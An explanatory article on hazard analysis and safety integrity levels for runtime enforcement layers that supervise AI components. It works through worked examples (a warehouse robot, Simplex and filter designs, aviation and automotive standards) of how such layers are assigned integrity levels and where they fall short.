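# Hazard analysis and safety integrity levels for runtime enforcement of AI components

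## What a runtime enforcement layer is, and what an integrity level measures

A runtime enforcement layer checks an AI component's inputs, state or outputs during operation and can block, alter or replace its actions. The AI component is the learned part of a system whose outputs can lead to harm, such as a perception network, a motion planner or a language-model agent. Engineers add enforcement layers because they cannot verify in advance how a learned component will behave in every situation. An enforcement rule is much smaller than the component, so engineers can specify it, test it and in some cases prove it correct.

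Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with such protective systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines functional safety as the safety that active electrical, electronic or programmable systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. Much of that standard depends on the integrity level, a graded target for how reliably a safety function must work and how rigorously engineers must develop it. This level is called the safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, and the development assurance level in aviation.

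Engineers disagree about whether to treat an enforcement layer as a separate safety system with its own integrity level or as part of the controller's design.

### A warehouse robot and its layer

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a robot that carries inventory between storage and picking stations at up to 2 m/s. It runs day and night in a space where pickers, maintenance staff and supervisors are always present. A lidar (a laser scanner) sweeps the full circle 30 times a second, and a depth camera faces forward. A neural network combines their data into a picture of the surroundings, and a planner chooses the path. Negri, who heads robot safety at Amazon Robotics, adds a runtime supervisor that can slow or stop the robot. He presents the design as a proposal still in development, so it can serve as an example but not as evidence that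 such a supervisor works. The example used here is a similar robot whose planner is also learned, so perception and planning together form the AI component.

Its enforcement layer has the same four parts as a filter on a software agent's tool calls (requests to run a command, send a message or change a file).

| Part | Warehouse robot | Filter on an agent's tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distance to the nearest person; the robot's own speed | The requested call, its arguments, the agent's permissions |
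| Decision rule | At most 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m; stop if a person is inside the braking distance | A list of permitted calls, with limits on each |
| Switch or actuator path | The circuit that cuts drive power and applies the brakes | The gateway through which every call must pass |
| Fallback action | Slow down or stop | Refuse the call, or hold it until a person approves it |

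Negri's speed limits help because a slower robot stops in a shorter distance. Suppose the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second (an assumed figure) and a tenth of a second passes between detection and braking. The robot then needs 1.2 m to stop from 2 m/s, but only 0.35 m from 1 m/s.

The fallback action deserves more attention than it usually gets, because stopping is not always safe. A stationary robot is nearly always safer than a moving one, though Negri counts a robot that cannot move among the hazards. An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping, and often a software agent can't either. If the filter refuses the second of three linked database changes, the half-finished job may do more damage than the finished one would have.

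Layers also differ in how they intervene. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods for agents that learn by trial and error. Some layers let the agent choose and then replace an unsafe choice with a safe one, while others remove the unsafe options before the agent chooses. To build either kind, engineers write a safety property in formal logic and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the actions that leave the system able to stay safe indefinitely, and the layer allows only those. For continuous motion, where nobody can list every action, designers can compute a mathematical boundary, called a control barrier function, and keep the agent's commands inside it. Könighofer and colleagues note that the versions that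 are easy to compute tend to be overly conservative.

A layer can also take control away from the AI component entirely. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller runs until a monitor finds the system close to the limit of what a simpler, verified controller could recover from. The simpler controller then takes over. Blocking a tool call is the most basic form of enforcement, since it offers no alternative action. The proofs behind the more elaborate forms hold only where the model of the environment is accurate. For example, if a shield was computed for a warehouse without forklifts, its guarantee does not cover forklifts.

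### From hazard to integrity level

A hazard is a system state that, with unfavourable conditions in the environment, leads to harm. For the robot, the hazard is moving at speed close to a person, and the unfavourable condition is that the person does not get out of the way. Analysts have several methods for finding hazards and their causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upward through the system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from the harmful event and work down through AND and OR gates to its causes. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Negri applied to his robot, they look for control actions that are unsafe in context and then work out why a controller would issue them.

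Lundteigen describes risk with three questions: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts estimate how often the hazardous event would occur without protection and divide that by the rate the operator or regulator will tolerate. The result is the required risk reduction.

In one of Lundteigen's examples, a closed valve lets pressure build up in a tank once a year. The tolerable rate is once in 1,000 years, so the design must reduce the rate by a factor of 1,000. An electronic shutdown function supplies a factor of 100 and a mechanical relief valve a factor of 10. The shutdown is a safety function, which means it must work to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a named hazard. It may fail on at most one demand in 100. That figure lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. The equipment that carries out the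 function is a safety-related system, meaning that its builders designate it for that purpose and develop it to the integrity the function needs.

Safety engineers call the factors of 100 and 10 risk reduction credit, meaning the amount by which a protection lowers the risk estimated in a safety argument. The factors can be multiplied only if the shutdown and the relief valve fail independently. They don't fail independently in a common-cause failure, where one cause disables both. In the robot, dirt on a shared lidar could disable both the AI component and the enforcement layer.

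Carmakers assign integrity levels differently. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event for severity of injury (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how commonly the car is in a driving situation where the malfunction would matter, and controllability is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Loss of braking at motorway speed, rated S3, E4 and C3, is therefore ASIL D. Analysts assign this level without considering how often the brakes actually fail, and the level then limits how often they may fail.

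### Demand modes and the SIL bands

A demand is an occasion on which the layer must act to prevent harm. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the three modes of operation in IEC 61508. In low-demand mode, the safety function acts only in response to a demand, and demands occur no more than once a year. In high-demand mode, it also acts only in response to a demand, but demands occur more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

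In low-demand mode, the measure is the probability that the function fails on demand (PFD). In the other two modes, it is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). Lundteigen gives the bands as follows.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
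| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

An integrity level uses one of two measures, depending on how often the protection has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a protection which rarely has to act can be broken for months without causing harm, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is broken when needed. If demands are frequent, a dangerous failure may lead directly to the hazardous event, so the relevant measure is how often the protection fails.

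The difference is not a technicality, as King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, shows with a plant example. A protective function fails dangerously once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and technicians test it annually. A failure therefore lies hidden for half a year on average, which makes the PFD 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the hazardous event occurs 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. Now raise the demands to 100 a year. The same multiplication gives two hazardous events a year, from a function that breaks once in 25 years, and that is impossible. For a single channel, the formula that covers both cases is

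H = λ (1 − e^(−DT/2))

where H is the rate of the hazardous event, λ the function's dangerous failure rate, D the demand rate and T the interval between tests. When D is small this shrinks to D × λT/2, the familiar low-demand product. When D is large the exponential vanishes and H equals λ.

The formula also shows that the boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode, at one demand a year, is a convention. The change is gradual and depends on how many demands fall between two tests. Under the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, a function also left low-demand mode if demands came more than twice as often as tests (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*). This distinction seldom matters for a layer on an AI component, because the component would have to be unusually reliable to need correcting less than once a year.

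### Why a level is more than a number

A random failure comes from physical degradation and happens at a rate that can be estimated. For example, a manufacturer can observe enough brake-circuit relays to estimate how often they weld shut with repeated use. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the designers mounted the robot's scanner at a height that misses a person kneeling to pick up a dropped box, the layer will miss that person every time, on every robot of that model, even if spare scanners are added at the same height.

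PFD and PFH work well for random failures but, as Lundteigen points out, they do not take every type of failure into account. They also give engineers no guidance on how to write the software or organise the project. This is why there is a level as well as a number. A higher SIL brings more and stricter requirements on hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools. The requirements on how the work is done are meant to keep the contribution of systematic faults negligible compared with the numerical target. Each development step must be documented at every level, but the documentation must be more effective at SIL 3 than at SIL 2, and more effective again at SIL 4. There is no recommendation on automated checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 1 and 2, but it is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4.

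The profession judges that certain kinds of careful work leave few enough faults behind, but nobody measures this the way one can measure a relay's failure rate. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, somewhat blurs the SIL that a function requires with the systematic capability that a piece of equipment has achieved. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft third edition separates them more clearly. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts its publication in early 2027.

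These requirements also cover hardware. The robot is a machine, and the machinery counterpart of IEC 61508 is IEC 62061, which IEC (2026) last amended in March. Its highest level is SIL 3. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety* that, under the standard's rule for SIL 2, a single channel is enough only if at least 90% of the device's failures are either safe or detected by built-in diagnostics. Between 60% and 90%, the designers must duplicate the device. In her example of a door switch that cuts power to a saw, the sensor reaches 92% and can be used alone, but the contactor reaches only 85% and must be duplicated.

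### The robot's target, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI component gives a dangerous command while a person is in the robot's path once every 10 operating hours. Each such command is a demand on the layer. A robot that runs around the clock produces 876 of them a year, so the layer is in high-demand mode and PFH is the right measure. Suppose also that the tolerable rate of the hazardous event, in which the robot keeps driving toward the person, is just under 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years of continuous operation.

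Lundteigen and colleagues show that if the layer is the only protection, its PFH must not exceed the tolerable rate of the hazardous event. A PFH just under 10⁻⁶ falls in the SIL 2 band, so the function "slow or stop before reaching a person" needs SIL 2. Machine builders who use the older ISO 13849 scale call this performance level d.

The demand rate drops out of the calculation because practically every undetected dangerous failure of the layer ends in a hazardous event. The next dangerous command arrives ten operating hours later on average, and the outcome would be practically the same if it arrived after one. An analyst who used the low-demand method instead would divide 10⁻⁶ by 0.1 and require a PFD just under 10⁻⁵, in a range beyond SIL 4 that Lundteigen regards as unrealistic to achieve.

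This reasoning covers only failures that disable the layer. It leaves out the miss fraction, which is the share of demands on which a working layer does not act because its rule, model or sensor does not cover the case, as with the kneeling person. If the AI component gave dangerous commands twice as often, hazardous events from missed cases would double, while those from hardware failures would stay at nearly the same rate. The robot therefore needs a PFH in the SIL 2 band to meet its target, but that alone is not enough.

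The tolerable rate was an assumption, which can be checked with the scoring matrix in IEC 62061. Analysts add up scores for how often people are exposed, how probable the hazardous event is and how hard the harm is to avoid, then use the total and the severity of the harm to find the level. On the scales that Lundteigen reproduces, the robot plausibly scores 5 for exposure, because people are always nearby, 5 for probability and 3 for avoidance, because a person has a small chance of dodging. The total of 13 gives SIL 2 if the worst outcome is a broken limb and SIL 3 if it is a death. The SIL 2 target therefore assumes that a collision at these speeds would break bones but not kill, and somebody would have to show that for a robot under a loaded shelf. The example keeps this milder assumption, although Negri's list of losses includes a worker's death.

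The target also applies to each robot separately. A fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously at the limit would produce nearly nine hazardous events a year. Not every event would cause an injury, but an operator who is comfortable with one event per robot every 114 years may be less comfortable with nine a year across the fleet.

### Which box receives the level

Strictly, a SIL applies to a function, not to a piece of equipment. But specific equipment carries out the function, from the sensor through the logic to the brakes, and that equipment has to meet the requirements. Lundteigen distinguishes two cases in machinery. Safety functions inside the machine's control system, such as one that keeps speed from rising uncontrolled, always operate in continuous mode. Separate functions that act when the control system fails usually operate in high-demand mode. Both modes use PFH, so the robot's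 target is SIL 2 in either case, but the equipment that has to meet it may be very different.

The robot's lidar and camera feed the AI component, which sends commands to the motion controller, which drives the wheels in a space where people walk. The enforcement layer sits across the command path and is connected to the brakes. Analysts who start from the same robot and the same tolerable rate can still disagree about which part of the system should receive the integrity level. Some assign SIL 2 to the layer and no level to the AI component. More cautious analysts treat the layer as part of the control system until its builders have shown that it is separate, so the requirement applies to everything in that larger system. Others point out that the layer may depend on a neural network to detect people, in which case the network performs a safety function and needs an integrity level itself.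 Still others start by looking for hazards in the whole loop, including operators and surroundings, because a collision can occur even when every part works as designed.

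## The view that the enforcement layer is the safety system

The most direct way to allocate the warehouse robot's SIL 2 requirement is to assign it to the enforcement layer and assign no level to the AI component. The AI component may then send any command, because the layer lets safe commands through and replaces the rest. Engineers only have to show that the layer works. Control engineers call this approach run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) expect it to become the main way of enforcing safety in real autonomous systems.

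### Why leave the AI component without a level

The alternative is to show that the AI component is itself safe, which is very hard to do by testing. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), human drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and a company would have to drive 275 million miles to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars do better. Those miles also stop counting as evidence once the software changes, and a learned component changes with every round of training.

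Mathematical proof takes too much work for large programs. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify. With a perception network, nobody can even write down exactly what it should compute, which is why engineers used machine learning for the task. The robot's enforcement layer, by contrast, consists of a few rules about speed and distance.

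Computer scientists call the part of a system on which safety depends its trusted base. Anything outside the trusted base can fail without causing harm. If the enforcement layer, its sensors and its brakes form the trusted base, engineers can concentrate their effort there. They don't have to repeat the work when somebody retrains the AI component, because the proof doesn't depend on that component. But they have to show that the layer's rule is sufficient for safety and that nothing outside the trusted base can interfere with it.

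The idea is older than machine learning. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the 747, runs alongside it and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that older, simpler design.

Even supporters hesitate to leave the main controller with no assurance. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a way to add confidence, and say that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

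### Simplex and the recovery region

The usual design for such a layer, Simplex, has four parts. In the robot, the complex controller is the AI component, which nobody has fully verified, and the safety controller only brakes. The monitor checks whether the safety controller could still keep the system safe, and the switch connects one of the two controllers to the wheels.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still complies with a rule against touching the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to use the recovery region, the set of states from which the safety controller can still keep the system safe, and the switch must act before the system leaves that region.

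For the robot, the recovery region follows from the stopping distance. With the same assumed brakes as before (2 m/s every second, after a tenth of a second), a robot moving at v metres per second toward a stationary person is in the recovery region if its distance d from the person, in metres, satisfies

d ≥ 0.1v + v²/4

The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 2 m/s they add up to 1.2 m.

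Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the AI component keeps commanding 2 m/s toward a person 1.5 m away. At each check, the monitor calculates where the command would leave the robot by the next check, without using any information about why the AI component issued it. The first result is 1.3 m from the person, which is inside the recovery region, so the command goes through. At the next check, the same command would take the robot to 1.1 m, which is outside the region. The switch therefore applies the brakes at 1.3 m, and the robot stops 10 cm from the person.

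The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the formula. If the person walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 1.65 m in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the boundary of the recovery region moves out from 1.2 m to 2.85 m. A layer that uses the formula for a stationary person would brake too late, even if its software contained no errors.

Engineers can work out the recovery region on paper for a robot with one speed and one distance, but often not for an aircraft, so the monitor simulates the fallback at every step instead. It accepts a command only if the safety controller could take over afterwards and bring the system to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such states a backup set. For a ground vehicle, these might be safe places to stand still; for a fixed-wing aircraft, circles to fly while waiting; and for a spacecraft,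 safe orbits. Longer simulations let the system travel further from its backup set, but they are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give some of this work to the complex controller. That controller may take the system outside the region the safety controller is known to handle, but only if it also proposes a series of actions that leads back. The enforcement layer simulates the proposal and stores it if it passes. If the next proposal fails, the layer carries out the stored one and then hands control to the safety controller.

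One Simplex layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has been in service on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and takes control when this path would come too close to the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller was a person, which supports the claim that such a layer can work without information about the controller it supervises.

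### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A Simplex layer chooses between two controllers, and the change from one to the other can be abrupt. A robot near the boundary may alternate between driving and full braking, which wears out the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative called an active set invariance filter, which changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. If x is the state of the system and u_des is the command that the AI component wants, the filter finds the command u that

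minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0

One or more constraints define which commands are safe in state x. If the AI component's command satisfies them all, the filter leaves it unchanged.

A common constraint limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink. For the robot, the margin is the distance to a stationary person minus the braking distance, ignoring the short delay. Suppose the margin's rate of shrinkage, in metres per second, may not exceed its current size in metres. When the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 3 m from the person, the margin is 2 m and the filter only prevents the robot from accelerating. At the same speed but 2 m away, the filter makes the robot slow by at least 1 m/s every second, and at 1 m it applies full braking. The filter therefore acts earlier than the Simplex switch but more gently. If the AI component is already braking hard enough, the filter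 does nothing.

To prove that a filter is safe, engineers must show that a system which always obeys the constraints stays in the safe set, and that from every state in that set, the motors and brakes can carry out at least one command that obeys the constraints. Without the second part of the proof, the filter could have no permitted command when it has to act.

Filters usually need more computation than a Simplex switch, and engineers also have to verify the optimisation routine. Filters suit physical motion better than software actions. A speed of 1.4 m/s is a sensible replacement for 2 m/s, but the nearest permitted alternative to a forbidden database command may be something nobody wanted. For tool calls, switching to a known fallback is usually the safer design.

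### How aviation software guidance assigns the levels

Three sets of rules allow engineers to assign the enforcement layer a higher safety integrity level than the component it supervises, but they differ in what they still require of that component.

DO-178C, issued in December 2011, is the main guidance for aircraft software. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, explain that a software level depends on the worst effect the software's faulty behaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is the strictest, and Level E has no objectives. According to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the 1992 edition required developers to meet 66 objectives for Level A software but only 28 for Level D.

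Rushby distinguishes between losing a function and having it malfunction, which is often worse. An autopilot that switches itself off leaves the crew with more work, whereas one that steers toward a mountain may kill everyone on board. If a monitor detects the malfunction and the other aircraft systems stop using the function's output, the malfunction becomes a loss of function.

This is the basis of the rule on safety monitoring, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists as section 2.4.3 of DO-178C. Developers may lower the monitored function to the level assigned for loss of that function, but the monitor must have the level of the worst failure it guards against. They must also show that the monitor covers the relevant faults and that no single failure disables both the monitor and the function.

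If a learned autopilot on a crewed cargo aircraft could cause a crash by issuing wrong commands, but losing it would be a major, survivable problem, the monitor needs Level A and the autopilot needs Level C. The autopilot could be assigned Level E, which has no objectives, only if the developers showed that losing it has no effect on safety. If the aircraft could not stay in the air without the autopilot, losing it would be catastrophic, and a monitor that only switched it off would not lower the level it needs. The developers would need a second controller that could fly the aircraft.

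### How ISO 26262 splits a requirement

Carmakers have more choice because the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which designers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to sufficiently independent elements. For example, loss of braking at motorway speed leads to an ASIL D requirement, which designers can split in three ways. Each new requirement is labelled with its own level followed by the original level in brackets, as in ASIL B(D).

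| Split | Enforcement layer | AI component |
|---|---|---|
| D(D) + QM(D) | ASIL D | Ordinary quality management (QM) |
| C(D) + A(D) | ASIL C | ASIL A |
| B(D) + B(D) | ASIL B | ASIL B |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, every split adds up to 4. This bookkeeping rule does not involve calculating failure rates. Where one element performs the normal function and the other guards it, the standard recommends giving the higher level to the guard.

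The split D(D) + QM(D) comes closest to the view that the layer is the safety system, but it lowers only the rigour with which the AI component's developers must work. Each of the two requirements must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, so the AI component must still aim to avoid the harm. The targets for random hardware failure also stay at their original level. If a shared camera or power supply can disable both elements, they lack the independence that justifies the split.

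### How ASTM F3269 assigns the levels

The standards organisation ASTM wrote a standard specifically for run-time assurance, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which is mainly about unmanned aircraft. ASTM still listed this edition as active in March 2026. Hobbs and colleagues note that the original version followed the Simplex design, while the revision allows filters.

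The function under supervision may be one that nobody developed to accepted aviation practice, and ASTM names machine learning as an example. The level applies to four components around it:

- an input manager, which checks data before the other components use it
- a safety monitor
- a switch
- one or more recovery functions

A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines what level these four components need. The designers set limits for the aircraft's behaviour in advance, and if the aircraft crosses one, the run-time assurance system has failed. The monitor therefore uses a tighter threshold that leaves time for recovery. Developers can change the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval.

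F3269 supports the view more clearly than the other rules do, but it does not treat the layer as a separate product. ASTM defines the run-time assurance system as the four components together with the function they supervise. Rushby adds that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems, so a manufacturer can't have a layer certified by itself and then add it to any autopilot.

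### What the AI component still has to achieve

Under all these rules, the designers have to consider how often the layer intervenes, because each intervention is a loss of the normal function and such losses also have a tolerable rate. Rushby gives the tolerable rate for failures in the third most serious category, which leads to Level C, as 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the learned autopilot gave a dangerous command once every ten hours, as the robot's AI component does, the crew would lose the autopilot 10,000 times more often than that rate allows, even if the monitor caught every dangerous command.

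A worse AI component also leads to more missed cases. For both reasons, under a reasonable version of the view, the AI component can go without a high integrity level but must still meet some performance requirements.

The F-16 system is good evidence that an enforcement layer is useful, but weaker evidence for relying on one alone. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If this means that it works on 98 of every 100 demands, its PFD is 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band. That would make it an excellent backup for trained pilots who rarely need it, but a poor one for an autopilot that needed it every day.

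### Whether a safe state is within reach

An enforcement layer can only protect a system that can reach a safe state. A software agent halfway through a set of linked database changes can reach one if the database can undo the unfinished changes. The layer then has a usable fallback, and the agent stays in the recovery region throughout the job. If the layer can only refuse the next call, the agent leaves the recovery region when it makes its first change.

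Sometimes the fallback is dangerous. For the F-16's collision-avoidance system, the designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly to perform the recovery, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave the pilot without protection during those periods. If an AI component were flying, its designers would need another argument for its safety during those periods.

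### Whether the layer can check the property

Some requirements cannot be enforced one step at a time. Abate and colleagues distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A violation of a safety property, such as "never enter this area", occurs at a definite moment. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as reaching a goal. No finite wait proves that the goal will never be reached, so the enforcement layer never has a definite violation to prevent. They argue that enforcing such a property amounts to designing the main controller again, which the layer was meant to avoid.

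A deadline removes part of the difficulty because a requirement such as "reach the goal before the battery runs out" can fail at a definite moment, which a layer can check. But to act early enough, the layer has to predict whether the rest of the route is possible, so it starts to resemble a planner.

Perception causes more trouble, because a layer that must keep a robot away from people has to locate them. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents across a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor on a self-driving car is unlikely to do all three. For example, if it brakes only when at least a tenth of its laser returns come from close range, it will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. With a lower threshold, it may brake for snowflakes. An algorithm that distinguishes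 snow from motorcycles would solve the problem, but it would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

Unnecessary interventions matter for safety as well as convenience. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in the studies of the F-16 system said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Jackson and colleagues propose a solution that keeps the layer simple. The AI component must send evidence, called a certificate, with each proposed action. To show that the road ahead is clear, it selects laser readings that passed through the space without meeting an obstacle. The sensor signs these readings digitally, so the AI component cannot invent them. The layer then checks only that the signatures are genuine and that the readings cover the path densely enough. This check does not require a neural network, even though finding good evidence may. They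 built a version for a model of obstacle detection by lidar, tried it on a race car and formally verified it. The sensors and actuators remain in the trusted base, so a faulty lidar can still defeat the scheme. It also works best for claims that a few readings can establish, such as that a path is clear, rather than claims such as that a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

### Whether the layer has enough authority to recover

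A layer may detect a problem in time but be unable to correct it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) provides some evidence from simulation. The car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel budget runs out. Tsai and Hariri inserted faults into the planner's commands that could make the car skip a checkpoint or take a detour that would exceed its fuel budget.

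Tsai and Hariri's layer predicts the result of each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would break a limit on driving safety or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. They ran 108 simulated drives with this layer and with each of five alternatives, varying the traffic, the checkpoint layout and the persistence of the faults.

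| Arrangement | Successful missions | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex layer that checks driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Layer that checks driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% |

A missed checkpoint is not in itself a hazard, so these success rates have little bearing on what integrity level a layer could reach. The failures are more informative. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 unsuccessful drives with the full layer, and in all of them the fallback had come on but had not been enough. Late or missing detection of the mission fault contributed to only nine. They conclude that the main limit was the car's ability to recover.

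The figure of 30 out of 30 is limited evidence, because any fallback that activates during a failed drive was by definition insufficient. It is more informative that 21 of the drives failed without late or missing detection, and that 24 involved a failure of driving safety, which the fallback was supposed to preserve. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the 30 failures.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. When the layer looked only one step ahead, it detected 97% of the faults, but 52% of the missions succeeded. When it looked four steps ahead, it detected 86% of the faults, and 72% of the missions succeeded. The car completed more missions when the layer caught fewer faults but caught them early enough for the car to recover.

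This was one small simulation, and Tsai and Hariri designed its faults themselves. The planner in the main experiment followed fixed rules, but the researchers also tested a learned controller in 36 drives per arrangement. Its success rate was 28% with no layer, 25% with a layer that checked only driving safety, and 75% with the full layer. These results suggest that the benefit does not depend on the kind of planner, but the researchers did not repeat the failure analysis for the learned controller.

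Under ASTM's definition of coverage, a run-time assurance system covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. Engineers who test only the monitor will overestimate the protection. Suppose a heavy load halves the robot's braking, so that it slows by only 1 m/s every second. Stopping from 2 m/s now takes 2.2 m instead of 1.2 m. A layer that still uses the 1.2 m figure will detect the person, reject the command and apply the brakes as designed, but the robot will still hit the person at about 1.3 m/s.

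## The view that the layer is part of the control system until shown separate

More cautious analysts assume that the layer is part of the control system and give it no risk reduction credit until its builders show that it is separate from the controller.

Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, describe a chemical plant accident that supports this caution, since a protective rule helped to cause it while working exactly as programmed. A computer controlled a batch reactor, and the rule told it to leave every flow unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred in the plant. The same program increased the flow of cooling water right after a catalyst went into the reactor. When a fault occurred just after the catalyst had gone in, the computer followed the rule and held the cooling water at its old rate.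 The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve.

### Why the default is no credit

When one team builds the controller and its protective rules, the two usually share a specification, a processor and sensors. Wilson and Black report that most control-system failures are systematic, and one mistake in a shared specification can easily affect both.

Analysts can also count the same benefit twice. Suppose a speed filter is running inside the planner's software while the robot's operator logs the commands that reach the motors and finds a dangerous one every ten hours. That rate already includes the filter's effect, so an analyst who divides it by ten to account for the filter credits the filter twice.

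Control systems also change more freely than safety systems do. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the process-safety committee ISA 84 since 1994, says in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis, that plants can generally alter an ordinary control loop without a formal change procedure, and that an operator may leave one in manual mode. AI software can be managed just as loosely. For example, any developer on a project may be able to edit the configuration file that lists the calls a filter permits.

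If analysts wrongly withhold credit for the layer, the owner pays for protection that the system doesn't need. Wrongly granting credit is more dangerous because it exposes people to a risk that the safety argument shows as already dealt with, so nobody looks for another protection.

### The four conditions in clause 7.5.2.4

IEC 61508 makes this default into a rule in clause 7.5.2.4 of its first part. The clause applies when failures of a control system place demands on a safety-related system and the designers do not want to designate the control system as safety-related too. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* reproduces a summary by IEC, which gives four conditions:

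1. The designers allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
2. They demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate they have allowed for.
3. They determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
4. The control system is separate and independent from all safety-related systems.

The robot's AI component is part of its control system. On the cautious view, the enforcement layer is also part of that system until the fourth condition is met.

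The first condition prevents designers from claiming a safety system's performance without doing the work a safety system requires. The upper limit of the SIL 1 band is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, so anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming at least SIL 1. Wilson and Black explain that if the control system failed so rarely, a separate protection might seem unnecessary, and safety would then depend on the control system.

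IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, sets the same limit. Marszal concedes that the limit is pessimistic for ordinary control loops, since a small plant with 100 of them would have about ten dangerous failures a year at that rate. The limit makes no difference for the robot, because its AI component gives a dangerous command once in 10 hours, which is 10,000 times the limiting rate, and nobody claims a lower rate.

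The second condition requires evidence, which can be operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. No such database covers a newly trained planner, so the robot's builders would need operating experience. The planner's high error rate makes this easier, because 1,000 hours should produce about 100 dangerous commands, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour, they would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous command. Either result is reliable only to the extent that future operation resembles past operation, and retraining the planner or moving the robot to a new warehouse can change the rate.

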